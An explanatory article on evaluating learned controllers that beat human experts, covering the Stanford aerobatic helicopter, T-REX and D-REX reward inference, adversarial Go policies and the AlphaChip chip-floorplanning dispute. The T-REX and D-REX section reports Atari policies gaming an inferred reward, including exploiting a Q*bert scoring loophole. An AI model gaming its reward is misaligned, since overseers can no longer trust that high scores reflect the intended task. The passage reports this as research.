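# Checking learned controllers that outperform human experts

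## What it means for a learned controller to outperform its teacher

A controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, that observes a system and chooses what to do to it next. A learned controller gets its rule for choosing from data or practice, rather than from an engineer who writes it by hand. Researchers have built learned controllers that fly model helicopters through aerobatics, arrange the blocks of a computer chip, hold a plasma in shape inside a fusion device, play Go and chess, and fly a fighter jet. Some of them do the job better, by some measure, than the people they learned from or were compared with.

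Someone deciding whether to use a new autopilot would naturally ask a good pilot to check it. If the autopilot flies better than the pilot, it is unclear how much weight to give the pilot's approval, and even less clear how to interpret the pilot's disapproval.

### A simple control task

The driving task in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) is a small but complete example. A car starts on a stretch of mapped road among other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and has nine seconds to reach a given point without hitting anything or leaving the road. At each step the controller receives the car's own state, the nearest road users within 50 metres and the nearby pieces of road. The *policy*, the rule that turns these observations into the next action, is a neural network with about 650,000 adjustable numbers.

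There are two basic ways to set those numbers. *Imitation* uses *demonstrations*, recordings of an expert doing the task, in this case logged trips by human drivers. It works by training the network to give high probability to whatever the driver did in each recorded situation. *Reinforcement learning* needs no driver. The policy takes actions, at first more or less at random, and a numerical *reward* scores the result: +1 for reaching the point, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Because this involves many crashes, it takes place in a *simulator*, a program that computes how the car and the traffic would move. Cornelisse and colleagues ran 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving.

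A *baseline* is the person, program or existing controller that the finished policy is compared with. "Outperforming the teacher" is a loose phrase because the baseline need not be the person who gave the demonstrations, and in several famous cases nobody gave any.

### Three ways past the expert

**Removing the expert's errors.** Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a policy that faithfully copies a group of experts cannot outperform the best of them. If the policy chooses each action exactly as often as the group did, its average reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's average reward.

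A learned controller can outperform its teacher by favouring the teacher's most frequent action in each situation over the rarer ones. If a driver meets the same hazard a hundred times, brakes correctly in eighty of them, and makes a different mistake in each of the other twenty, a policy that reproduces those frequencies will also go wrong twenty times in a hundred, while one that always takes the most frequent action will brake every time. Researchers call the shift towards the most frequent action low-temperature sampling, and with many experts it amounts to a majority vote.

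Zhang and colleagues tried this on chess. They trained networks to predict the next move in online games between players rated below a ceiling. With ceilings of 1000 and 1300, the networks played at about 1500 when they nearly always chose the move they predicted was most likely. A ceiling of 1500 produced no gain. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with mistakes added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. A measurement of how varied the recorded moves were fits this explanation.

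Voting removes only the mistakes that differ from one expert to the next, so it does not correct a misconception they all share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built artificial experts who each knew a fifth of a set of facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on a hundred of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Abreu and colleagues also describe models that learn each topic from the experts who know it, or that combine facts no single expert had all of. Removing errors is a modest achievement on its own, and Zhang and colleagues say it offers no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised. The Stanford helicopter outperformed its pilot mostly by removing errors. It used several flawed flights to infer the manoeuvre he had been trying to fly.

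**Optimising a reward directly.** Demonstrations can also be evidence of what the expert wanted. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) compares two imitation methods with a third that infers a reward from the demonstrations and then maximises it. The imitation methods usually failed to beat the average demonstration. The third method clearly beat the demonstrations on two simulated robots, but on another robot it did worse than the demonstrator in one of the tests.

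When people can specify the reward themselves, they can train a controller without an expert. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a driving policy that started with random parameters and learned entirely by reinforcement learning. Recordings of real traffic supplied only the scenes and destinations. A second policy, which takes camera images as input, learned from the first one's driving and scored 95.3 on a benchmark where the recorded human driver scores 94.8. This half-point lead is on a single formula, and the part of the planner that ranks candidate trajectories was trained on targets from the same family of scores, which the human driver was not trying to maximise.

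The main weakness of this approach is the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may end up driving backwards, sideways or in the oncoming lane. An earlier driving system needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally and cautiously.

Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the opponent is a copy of the policy, so the opponent improves as the policy does. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with the rules of Go and random play. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

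A Go program only has to win to play well, but a driving policy has to share the road with people. In self-play, it can learn habits that work only among copies of itself. When Cornelisse and colleagues tested their self-play policy among replayed human traffic, it caused a collision in 2.1% of tests. When they also trained it to stay close to half an hour of recorded human driving, the rate fell to 0.7%.

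The well-known cases follow different routes. The Stanford helicopter and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol both learned from human demonstrations, and AlphaGo then improved further through self-play. The chip and plasma controllers learned from a reward and were compared with human experts or their designs only afterwards. When demonstrations exist, a tester can compare the policy with the source it learned from in the same situation. Otherwise, someone has to choose a baseline, and a weak one can make almost any controller look superior.

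### Better on average, better everywhere, safe to use

People often confuse three claims about a policy that "outperforms" an expert, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

A learned controller is usually said to outperform its teacher when it is better on average. Zhang and colleagues define this as earning a higher mean reward over a set of test situations than the best single expert. The result depends on the reward and the test set, and the mean can hide large differences. The chess networks gained most of their strength by playing much better in a small share of positions. In the driving study, the policy from pure self-play and the one with half an hour of human data had almost the same overall score in human traffic, 0.967 and 0.968. The first caused three times as many collisions, but the second left the road more often, so the differences cancelled out in the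 score.

The claim that a controller is better than its teacher in every situation is far stronger, and for complex tasks it is probably false more often than not. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs. Legal play can therefore reach positions in which a player who would never win an ordinary game against KataGo would do better than KataGo does. Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so no sample of ordinary games was likely to include these.

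A controller can fly a rounder loop than its teacher and still be slightly more likely to crash, so outperforming the teacher doesn't show that it is safe to use. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report that their expert pilot agreed the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. They also report that it was "nearly" as reliable as a human pilot for most of the manoeuvres.

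Even a controller that causes less harm on average than humans do may not be safe enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a common criterion for releasing a self-driving car, that it should be at least as safe as a human-driven one, usually measured by deaths. Suppose, as an invented example, that self-driving cars cut a city's road deaths from ten a year to six, but pedestrian deaths rise from two to four. The cars meet the criterion, but pedestrians could reasonably object. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes this kind of risk transfer, along with negligence, among the reasons why a net risk "better than human driver" is not enough.

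Safety standards tend to define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) notes that people can read such definitions as requiring either no risk or sufficiently low risk, and that a vehicle in open traffic can meet only the second requirement. Someone has to decide what level of risk is low enough, and comparing average performance does not determine that level.

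### The checks that weaken

Counting how often a policy agrees with the expert is easy and quite informative when the policy is a beginner, but it stops being useful near the top level of skill. Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one on human games and one by self-play. The first matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions from professional games and the second in 49.0%, but the second was a much stronger player.

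Disagreement with professionals isn't a sign of strength either, because a larger self-taught network, trained for forty days, agreed with them 51.3% of the time. Past a certain level, agreement stops tracking skill. Checks against outcomes were more reliable. The smaller self-taught network predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the human-trained one, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

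A related problem is that the *expert's sense that an action looks wrong* no longer distinguishes mistakes from good moves that are new to the expert. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences nobody had known before, and an expert with a veto might well have rejected them. But some of KataGo's moves against its adversary looked wrong and were in fact mistakes. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes the positions in which such attacks succeed as easy for a human to play correctly. An expert's surprise is therefore still a good reason to examine a move more closely.

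*Records of past practice* weaken because they cover only the situations that the old drivers, pilots or players got into. According to *DriveZero*, each logged scene contains a single outcome, recoveries from dangerous positions are rare, and the situations a new policy creates for itself are missing. In that project's training simulator, a vehicle that enters the recording late may join the scene only if the learned car is within 5 metres and about 20 degrees of where the human driver's car was then. Otherwise the vehicle might appear in an implausible place, or on top of the learned car. A policy that drives differently from the human, as its builders hope it will, will soon be outside that range, where the recording can't supply new vehicles.

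Experts can still judge a controller that outperforms them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of checking robot policies and found that human verdicts, though slow and expensive, stay closest to what the task was meant to achieve. Good scores on cheaper, more frequent checks tend to reveal less about the task. The helicopter pilot could not have flown the controller's loops, but he could see that they were better than his. Judging a result is often easier than judging the decision that led to it, but the result must be visible and it must be acceptable to wait for it.

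In the table, "established" refers to average performance under the conditions of the comparison, and never to the stronger claims.

| Case | Learned from | Compared with | Superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford aerobatic helicopter | A pilot's demonstrations | The same pilot's demonstrations | Limited to some measures: better flight performance, slightly lower reliability |
| AlphaGo | Human games, then self-play | Professional Go players | Established |
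| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | Earlier versions of AlphaGo | Established |
| KataGo | Self-play | Other Go programs and professionals | Established, with known positions in which it fails |
| Chip floorplanning | A reward built from proxy measures | Human designers and existing software | Disputed |
| Plasma control | A reward, in a simulator | Conventional controllers designed by experts | Limited to some measures |
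| AI-flown fighter jet | Reinforcement learning in simulators | Human fighter pilots | Limited to simulated dogfights |

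## How a helicopter controller exceeded the pilot it learned from

Between 2006 and 2010, Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng of Stanford University, with several colleagues, built controllers that flew a model helicopter through manoeuvres only exceptional pilots can manage. The helicopter was radio-controlled, about 1.35 metres long, and of a type hobbyists fly in aerobatic competitions. Helicopters are unstable and crash without constant correction, and in aerobatics they must also reverse their rotor's thrust whenever they turn upside down.

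At first, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues wrote out the desired flight path themselves. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* describes flips, rolls and "funnels", fast circles flown sideways with the nose or tail pointing at the centre. The helicopter flew twelve circuits of one funnel with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can keep that up for one or two circuits.

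The flips and rolls were only at a novice's level, and the method failed completely on the tic-toc. In this manoeuvre, the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings like an upside-down pendulum. Pitch, height, sideways motion and thrust all affect one another, and none of the paths the team wrote by hand worked. Their pilot, Garett Oku, could fly a tic-toc, though never perfectly and never the same way twice. Replaying his stick movements didn't work either, because the wind differs on every flight.

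### Estimating the flight the pilot intended

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) treated each demonstration as a flawed version of the flight that Oku, the pilot, was attempting, which nobody had actually flown. Oku flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team usually kept the best five or so.

Coates and colleagues estimated the timing of each demonstration along with the intended flight, because taking the average position at each second would not recover that flight. One demonstration may run half a second ahead of another, so the average mixes a helicopter that is still upright with one that has already turned over. The averaged path may be impossible for any helicopter to fly.

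In their model, z<sub>t</sub> is the intended flight at time t: the helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, together with the control inputs. The j-th measurement in demonstration k is y<sub>k,j</sub>, and it relates to the intended flight as follows:

y<sub>k,j</sub> = z<sub>τ(k,j)</sub> + δ<sub>k,j</sub> + ω<sup>y</sup>

Here τ(k,j) is the moment of the intended flight to which the measurement belongs. The term δ<sub>k,j</sub> is drift, the slow wandering from position that even experts find hard to prevent. Each ω, here and below, is a random error with a mean of zero, and the algorithm estimates how widely these errors spread. Drift changes gradually, and separately in each demonstration:

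δ<sub>k,j+1</sub> = δ<sub>k,j</sub> + ω<sup>δ</sup>

The intended flight must also be physically possible, or nearly so:

z<sub>t+1</sub> = f(z<sub>t</sub>) + β<sub>t</sub> + ω<sup>z</sup>

β<sub>t+1</sub> = β<sub>t</sub> + ω<sup>β</sup>

The function f is a rough general model of how the helicopter moves, and β<sub>t</sub> is a slowly changing correction for the errors that f makes at that point of the manoeuvre. A further equation lets the pilot give advice:

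a<sub>t</sub> = g(z<sub>t</sub>) + ω<sup>a</sup>

The function g picks out a feature of the flight, such as position, and a<sub>t</sub> is the value the pilot says it should have. To model timing, the algorithm gives the hidden flight twice as many steps as the average demonstration. It matches each new measurement in a demonstration to a point one, two or three steps further along the hidden flight, with probabilities that it also learns.

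Knowing either the intended flight or the timing of each demonstration would make the other easy to find, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two. It starts by spreading each demonstration evenly along the intended flight. A Kalman smoother, a standard method for estimating a path from noisy measurements, then calculates the most likely flight given the current timing. Dynamic time warping, which speech researchers use to match recordings of words spoken at different speeds, improves the timing given that flight. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best overall solution, but it worked well in practice. The loops it inferred were rounder and more consistent than the ones Oku had flown, although nobody had specified that loops should be round.

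### Errors the pilot repeats

Suppose, as an invented example, that a pilot flies a manoeuvre nine times and at a given moment is typically 3 metres from where he meant to be, with errors that are independent from one flight to the next. The average of the nine positions has a typical error of 3/√9, or 1 metre. Now suppose that he also misjudges the distance and always flies 2 metres too far south. The error in flight k is then c + e<sub>k</sub>, where c is the shared error and e<sub>k</sub> the independent one, and the average error is

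c + (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> + … + e<sub>9</sub>)/9

The second, independent part shrinks as the number of flights grows, but the first stays at 2 metres. With five flights, about as many as the Stanford team used, the independent part would still be about 1.3 metres.

The Stanford algorithm does much more than average the demonstrations, but from demonstrations alone it still cannot remove an error they all share. A majority vote among chess players has the same limit. The algorithm models a separate drift for each demonstration, with a mean of zero, so if every flight wanders south in the same way, the most likely explanation under the model is that the pilot wanted to go south.

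The pilot's advice can correct this. The team specified that the helicopter should stay in place during flips, rolls and tic-tocs, and that vertical loops should stay in one vertical plane. They allowed some deviation, since nobody can flip a helicopter exactly on the spot. Such advice works only where the pilot can say what he was trying to do.

### From a flight path to a controller

The controller must also predict how the helicopter will respond to its commands. The team fitted the general model f to about 20 minutes of piloted flight. The model left out the air that the rotor stirs up, which their instruments could not measure, and in some manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration were off by as much as 3g.

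The aligned demonstrations offered a way round this. Whenever the helicopter reaches the same point in the same manoeuvre, the air around it is probably doing much the same thing. The team therefore fitted a separate version of the model for each moment t, in which data from another moment t′ had the weight

W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²)

The constant σ was usually between one and two seconds. Data from exactly the right moment gets a weight of 1, data from σ seconds away gets about 0.37, and data from 3σ seconds away gets almost 0.

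With a path and a model, computing the controller is a fairly standard problem. Let e<sub>t</sub> be the difference between the helicopter's actual state and the target, and u<sub>t</sub> the control input, measured from its own target value. The reward at each step is

−e<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>Q e<sub>t</sub> − u<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup>R u<sub>t</sub>

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the matrices Q and R set how heavily each kind of error and control effort counts. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes in the controls. If the helicopter's response were linear, the best policy would be a correction proportional to the error, u<sub>t</sub> = K<sub>t</sub>e<sub>t</sub>, and a computer could calculate every K<sub>t</sub> by working backwards from the end of the flight. Because the real response is not linear, the program approximates it as linear near the current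 path, solves that problem, and repeats. In the air, it does this again 20 times a second, each time for the next two seconds of flight, and the resulting policy contains no neural network.

After each flight, the team could add the new data to the model and fly again. During the first autonomous airshow, a long sequence of different manoeuvres, the typical distance from the target path was 3.29 metres. Refitting the model reduced this distance to 1.75 metres. Abbeel and colleagues report that they could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour.

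### The flights and the comparison with the pilot

A list of videos from Stanford University dates the first tic-tocs to September 2007 and the first full airshow to that November. The main results were these:

| Manoeuvre | Source of the target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls in place | Several demonstrations, plus advice to stay in place | Position spread of about 2.3 m, against 4.6 m for the 2006 controller |
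| Tic-toc | Several demonstrations, plus advice to stay in place | Flown on the first attempt |
| Two airshows | Several demonstrations, plus advice on some manoeuvres | Completed without pauses between manoeuvres |
| Landing without engine power | The pilot's best demonstration, slowed down | 25 gentle landings, no damage |
| Chaos (flipping while spinning rapidly) | Demonstrations of flips only | Sustained flight, spinning at about 320 degrees a second |

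None of these figures compares the controller with Oku. The spread of 2.3 metres is an improvement on the team's earlier controller. The airshow errors are distances from a path that the algorithm inferred, and a controller could follow a badly inferred path very closely. The evidence for the comparison with Oku consists of videos, his own opinion, and charts that show three of his demonstrations beside the target and a representative autonomous flight.

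The charts support the claim that the controller was more consistent, but it is less clear how far it outperformed the pilot overall. According to the summary of the 2008 paper, the controller outperformed the pilot's demonstrations "in all cases". According to the introduction, it performed "as well, and often even better", and the 2010 article makes only this weaker claim. Oku told a reporter that the helicopter flew more smoothly and consistently than he could (Oremus, 2008, *Self-flying Stanford robocopter learn tricks though observation*). This was not a blind test, because he had helped to build the helicopters and knew which flights were autonomous. On the other hand, he was conceding that a machine had beaten him at his speciality, and anyone could watch the videos.

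The number of flights matters more for judging reliability than for judging quality. Twenty-five successful landings out of twenty-five is a good record, but a controller that failed 11% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it. For the aerobatics, Abbeel and colleagues report only a "large number of successful trials", without a total. They reasonably add that a record of successful flights is also the only guarantee anyone has for a human pilot.

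The landings also show that an expert's way of doing a task may not suit the machine. Oku could judge height better than the helicopter's sensors could, so he preferred to come in fast and convert the speed into rotor speed at the last moment. The computer measured rotor speed better than he did and could keep it steady on the way down, so a slower version of his landing was safer for the computer than an exact copy.

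Throughout the testing, a human pilot could take control from the computer. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while the safety pilot held down a switch on his transmitter, and when he let go, his own sticks took over. This was a small-scale form of the arrangement later used on the AI-flown fighter. It was useful at least once, when, according to Oremus, shifting clouds made the tracking camera lose the helicopter. The computer sounded an alarm, and the researchers took control and landed safely. The helicopter also could not sense wind, so a sudden gust could disrupt its flight. Watching it fly a loop well gives an observer little idea of what will happen when the camera loses track of it.

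### Why this controller was easy to accept

The team had no formal definition of good flying. According to *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), they settled on "whatever an expert radio control pilot does at an airshow". The controller was therefore judged by the pilot's own standard, and it outperformed him by meeting that standard more closely than he did.

Oku was therefore in a good position to judge it. He could say what a flip was supposed to look like, he saw the whole result within minutes, and he recognised it as the manoeuvre he had been attempting, so he didn't have to take the purpose of any movement on trust. The intermediate step could also be checked, because Coates and colleagues published animations in which a white helicopter flies the inferred path alongside the demonstrations. If the algorithm had inferred the manoeuvre incorrectly, a pilot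 could have seen the mistake there. The stakes were also low because nobody was on board.

### Inferring the goal from rankings

Often nobody can draw the goal as a path. A player may know that one game went better than another without being able to say what the ideal game would look like. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced a method for this situation called T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. It starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give a reward r(s) to each state s. Let R(A) be the sum of these rewards over a stretch of play A. For two stretches A and B, the probability that B comes from the better demonstration is

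P(B better than A) = exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 3, this gives P = 0.73. Training adjusts the network to minimize the sum of −log P over all the ranked pairs, which raises the predicted probability of the rankings in the training data. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with the highest possible inferred reward, which may be well above that of any demonstration.

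T-REX learned to play eight Atari games from demonstrations by partly trained programs. It beat the best demonstration in seven and scored zero in the eighth, Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. But a high score did not always mean that it had inferred the right goal. In Pong, the network had learned to reward long games that neither side clearly won. In Q\*bert, the policy scored over 32,000 against a best demonstration of 800, even though the inferred reward was a poor guide to the true score. It did this by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick absent from the demonstrations.

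People also make mistakes when they rank. When paid workers compared videos of the demonstrations, their choices matched the true scores between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones. It ranks the results by how much randomness was added, on the assumption that more randomness means worse play. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, though in one of them (Q\*bert again) it used a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. In Pong it did much worse than the average demonstration.

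Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrations on average:

G > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

G is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the demonstrations. The quantity d measures how far the learned policy's behaviour differs from that of the best policy, and e is the largest error in the inferred reward at any state. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, the last term is 200 times e. The proof covers rewards that are weighted sums of features. A policy may beat its teacher even when the condition fails. The guarantee helps least with very good experts, because they leave only a small gap G and the inferred reward must then be almost exact.

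An inferred reward is a proxy for the result that matters, and maximising it will push a policy towards situations where the two differ. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that the inferred reward was worse when irrelevant features accompanied good behaviour, when the stated preferences contained errors, and when information about the situation was missing. Optimising a wrong reward then took the policy into situations unlike those in the training data, where its predicted reward was high and its true reward was low. Checking the inferred reward on the original demonstrations would probably miss this problem.

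Later work still learns from rankings but questions the assumptions behind the approach. *TROFI* (2025) uses the T-REX formula to assign rewards to existing recordings. *SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX for long tasks, where one part of a demonstration may not be comparable with another. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) drops the assumption that adding noise steadily worsens performance, since this may not hold in more complex tasks. It instead infers how skilled each demonstrator was.

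*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, which may be more useful for checking a controller. It recovers every reward function that fits the demonstrations, given a stated limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. Human comparisons can then narrow the set. If two reward functions in the set lead to different behaviour, the demonstrations are not enough to determine what the expert wanted, and someone has to ask the expert.

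## Choosing the measure and the comparison in chip floorplanning

Nobody can tell how fast a computer chip will run by looking at its layout, whereas the Stanford pilot could see whether a loop was round. To find out whether a learned policy lays out chips better than engineers do, a tester has to choose a measure and a baseline, and either choice can determine the result. Google researchers published such a policy in *Nature* in 2021 and later named it AlphaChip. Specialists still dispute whether it beats older methods.

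### Placing the blocks one at a time

A chip design starts as a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. Most components are standard cells, tiny logic circuits that can number in the millions. A few hundred are *macros*, much larger blocks such as memories. Designers usually place the macros first. This step, macro placement, is the hard part of floorplanning because a poor arrangement leaves long wires that slow signals, or requires more wires in one region than will fit.

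Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) presents the task as a kind of game. Software divides the chip area into a grid and groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters. The policy, a neural network that reads the netlist as a graph, places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. A simpler program then arranges the clusters around the macros, pulling connected blocks together and pushing overlapping ones apart. The policy receives a reward only after this step. Before it works on a new chip, it can train on blocks from earlier ones, which Google calls pre-training.

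The main competing methods do not use learning. *Simulated annealing*, a method from the 1980s, starts with a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps improvements, but it also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck in a mediocre layout, and does so less often as the run goes on. Analytical placers, such as RePlAce from the University of California, San Diego, turn the problem into a smooth mathematical function and move many components at once. Companies such as Cadence also sell their own placers.

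### The proxy cost

What a designer wants to know is how the chip performs once software has placed every cell and routed every wire. That calculation is too slow to repeat for each layout a policy tries in training, so AlphaChip's reward is the negative of a proxy measure. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula:

proxy cost = wirelength + γ × density + λ × congestion

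To estimate wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each group of points that must be wired together and adds the rectangle's width to its height. Three points at (1, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 6) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so their estimated length is 7. The program averages these lengths over all the groups and divides by the width plus the height of the chip. Density is the average fullness of the fullest tenth of the grid cells. For congestion, the program estimates how much of the wiring space in each cell is taken and averages the highest 5% of these estimates. A lower total is better.

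The *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both weights, Google's released code sets γ to 1 and λ to 0.5, and Google engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5 for both. No term in the formula measures whether signals arrive on time, so a policy can lower its proxy cost without making the chip faster.

### The 2021 claim and the first two challenges

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and their colleagues wrote in *Nature* that in under six hours their method produced floorplans "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Pre-training took another 48 hours. They tested the method on five blocks of the TPU, Google's own AI chip, against human designers, RePlAce and simulated annealing. Google kept the five blocks secret, so no outsider could repeat the test.

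The first challenge came from inside Google, in a manuscript called "Stronger Baselines" by Satrajit Chatterjee and others. It argued that the *Nature* team had compared its policy with a weak version of annealing. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, reports that "Stronger Baselines" added two kinds of move to the annealing program, gave it better starting layouts, and allowed both methods the same amount of computing. Annealing then usually reached a lower proxy cost than the policy, and sooner. Google declined to publish the manuscript and dismissed Chatterjee in 2022, and he sued.

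Google's Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) give a different account in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They report that a Google committee found the manuscript's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They say they gave the committee short scripts that let the policy beat the improved annealing. The manuscript used 17 public circuits, which anyone can test, and 20 TPU blocks, where nobody outside Google can settle the argument.

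The San Diego group did so. Google had released part of its code in 2022, and Cheng and colleagues spent months reconstructing two components that it supplied only as compiled programs. Their assessment covers the 17 public circuits and three larger open designs, each in two manufacturing technologies. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the policy on all 17 circuits and in four of the six larger cases, but the policy did better on total timing in four of those six. On the two biggest designs, human experts beat the policy on the final results.

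They also found that Google's code grouped the standard cells using positions that a commercial tool had already worked out, a step the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. With those positions, the policy's layouts needed 7% to 10% less wire than with meaningless ones.

According to Communications of the ACM (2023), some specialists did not want to discuss the matter openly because of Google's influence over research resources. That may be one reason so few groups attempted a replication.

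### The journals step in

In September 2023 *Nature* told readers in a note added to the paper that its performance claims "have been called into question" and that the editors were investigating. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego group, now retracted the commentary he had written to introduce the paper in 2021. A year later *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Google released a pre-trained version of the network at the same time. Goldie and colleagues report that an editor told them "there is little that actually needs correcting".

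In a new experiment reported in the addendum, the policy did about as well without the disputed starting positions, but the experiment covered only one new TPU block. A reader commenting on Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* (2024) pointed out that the block was sparsely filled, which would have made a bad layout hard to produce. The magazine asked Google for results on public test cases and did not get them. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told the magazine that people "cannot say the claims are wrong", but that Google could have published such results. *Nature*'s decision settles whether the paper needed a correction, but it does not provide the comparison with a stronger baseline that the critics had asked for.

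Markov published his critique in the same magazine in November 2024, after a preprint the year before. His article argues that the proxy ignores timing, that the baselines were weak, and that the comparison did not count pre-training. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) adds that no reinforcement-learning method finished in the top five of an open placement contest in 2023. The article also alleges misconduct, which Google's authors deny. They also say that Markov did not disclose that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines", or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. The ACM, which publishes the magazine, has since placed an expression of concern above the article. The notice announces an investigation into the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures, and contains no finding.

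Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest in the outcome. Kahng helped to develop RePlAce, one of the methods the AlphaChip team claimed to beat. That team founded Ricursive, a company that investors valued at $4 billion after its first large funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). These interests are a good reason to give more weight to results that outsiders can reproduce, though they do not show whose numbers are right.

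### Google's objections and the second assessment

*That Chip Has Sailed* mostly criticizes the 2023 San Diego study. The San Diego group answered with a larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. The table lists each objection with the group's answer. "Collectors" are the parallel processes that try out layouts to produce training data.

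| Objection | Answer in the updated assessment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The policy had no pre-training, its main advantage | Used Google's pre-trained network, and also pre-trained its own | Google has not released the blocks it practised on |
| Far less computing: 26 collectors and 8 GPUs, against 512 and 16 in *Nature* | 256 collectors and 8 GPUs, a setup that Google's later work recommends | Still half the *Nature* hardware |
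| Training stopped too early | Doubled the training length and repeated failed runs | Some runs still failed |
| 45 nm and 12 nm designs do not represent modern chips | Added 7 nm designs, including Google's one public block | The fully routed 7 nm tests use an academic process |
| Rebuilding Google's code may have introduced errors | Google's own program computes the reported proxy costs | Very little |
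| The commercial placer is secret and newer than AlphaChip | Versions from before the *Nature* paper gave similar results on one design | The software is still secret |
| The test of starting positions was contrived | Repeated it with newer code, and the positions made little difference | Nothing: the new result supports Google |
| The proxy study used one 45 nm design and only low-cost layouts | Repeated it with twice as many layouts of a 7 nm design | Still one design and only low-cost layouts |
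| Outsiders could not obtain the test designs | Published the open designs and scripts, and others reproduced the annealing results | The 12 nm designs are proprietary |
| The 2023 study had no peer review | Two rounds of review at a journal | Nothing |

Cheng and colleagues list no remaining gap for any of the objections they answer, but they still had less computing power than Google. This shortfall probably matters less than it seems. In follow-up work, Google attributed the quality of its results to the amount of data in each training step, which Cheng's group matched, and found that extra collectors only saved time. On Google's public block, the group's trained policies reached proxy costs of 0.761 and 0.772, lower than the 0.787 of the best run Google had posted. That result would be surprising if the group had set up the training badly.

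A more serious limitation is that the study tests the 2021 version of the method. Google now recommends a better program, DREAMPlace, for arranging the standard cells, but the main results do not include the version that uses it. The updated assessment is therefore strong evidence about the published claim but weaker evidence about whatever Google uses today.

### One processor under two measures

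BlackParrot is a public design for a four-core processor with 220 macros. Cheng and colleagues laid it out with each method in a 45 nm technology, then used the same commercial software to place the cells and route the wires. The target was one clock tick every 1.3 nanoseconds. *Slack* is the time a signal has to spare, and a negative value means the signal arrives late. Total negative slack is the sum of the negative values, so a total closer to zero is better.

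| Method | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Total negative slack (ns) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,486 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.31 |
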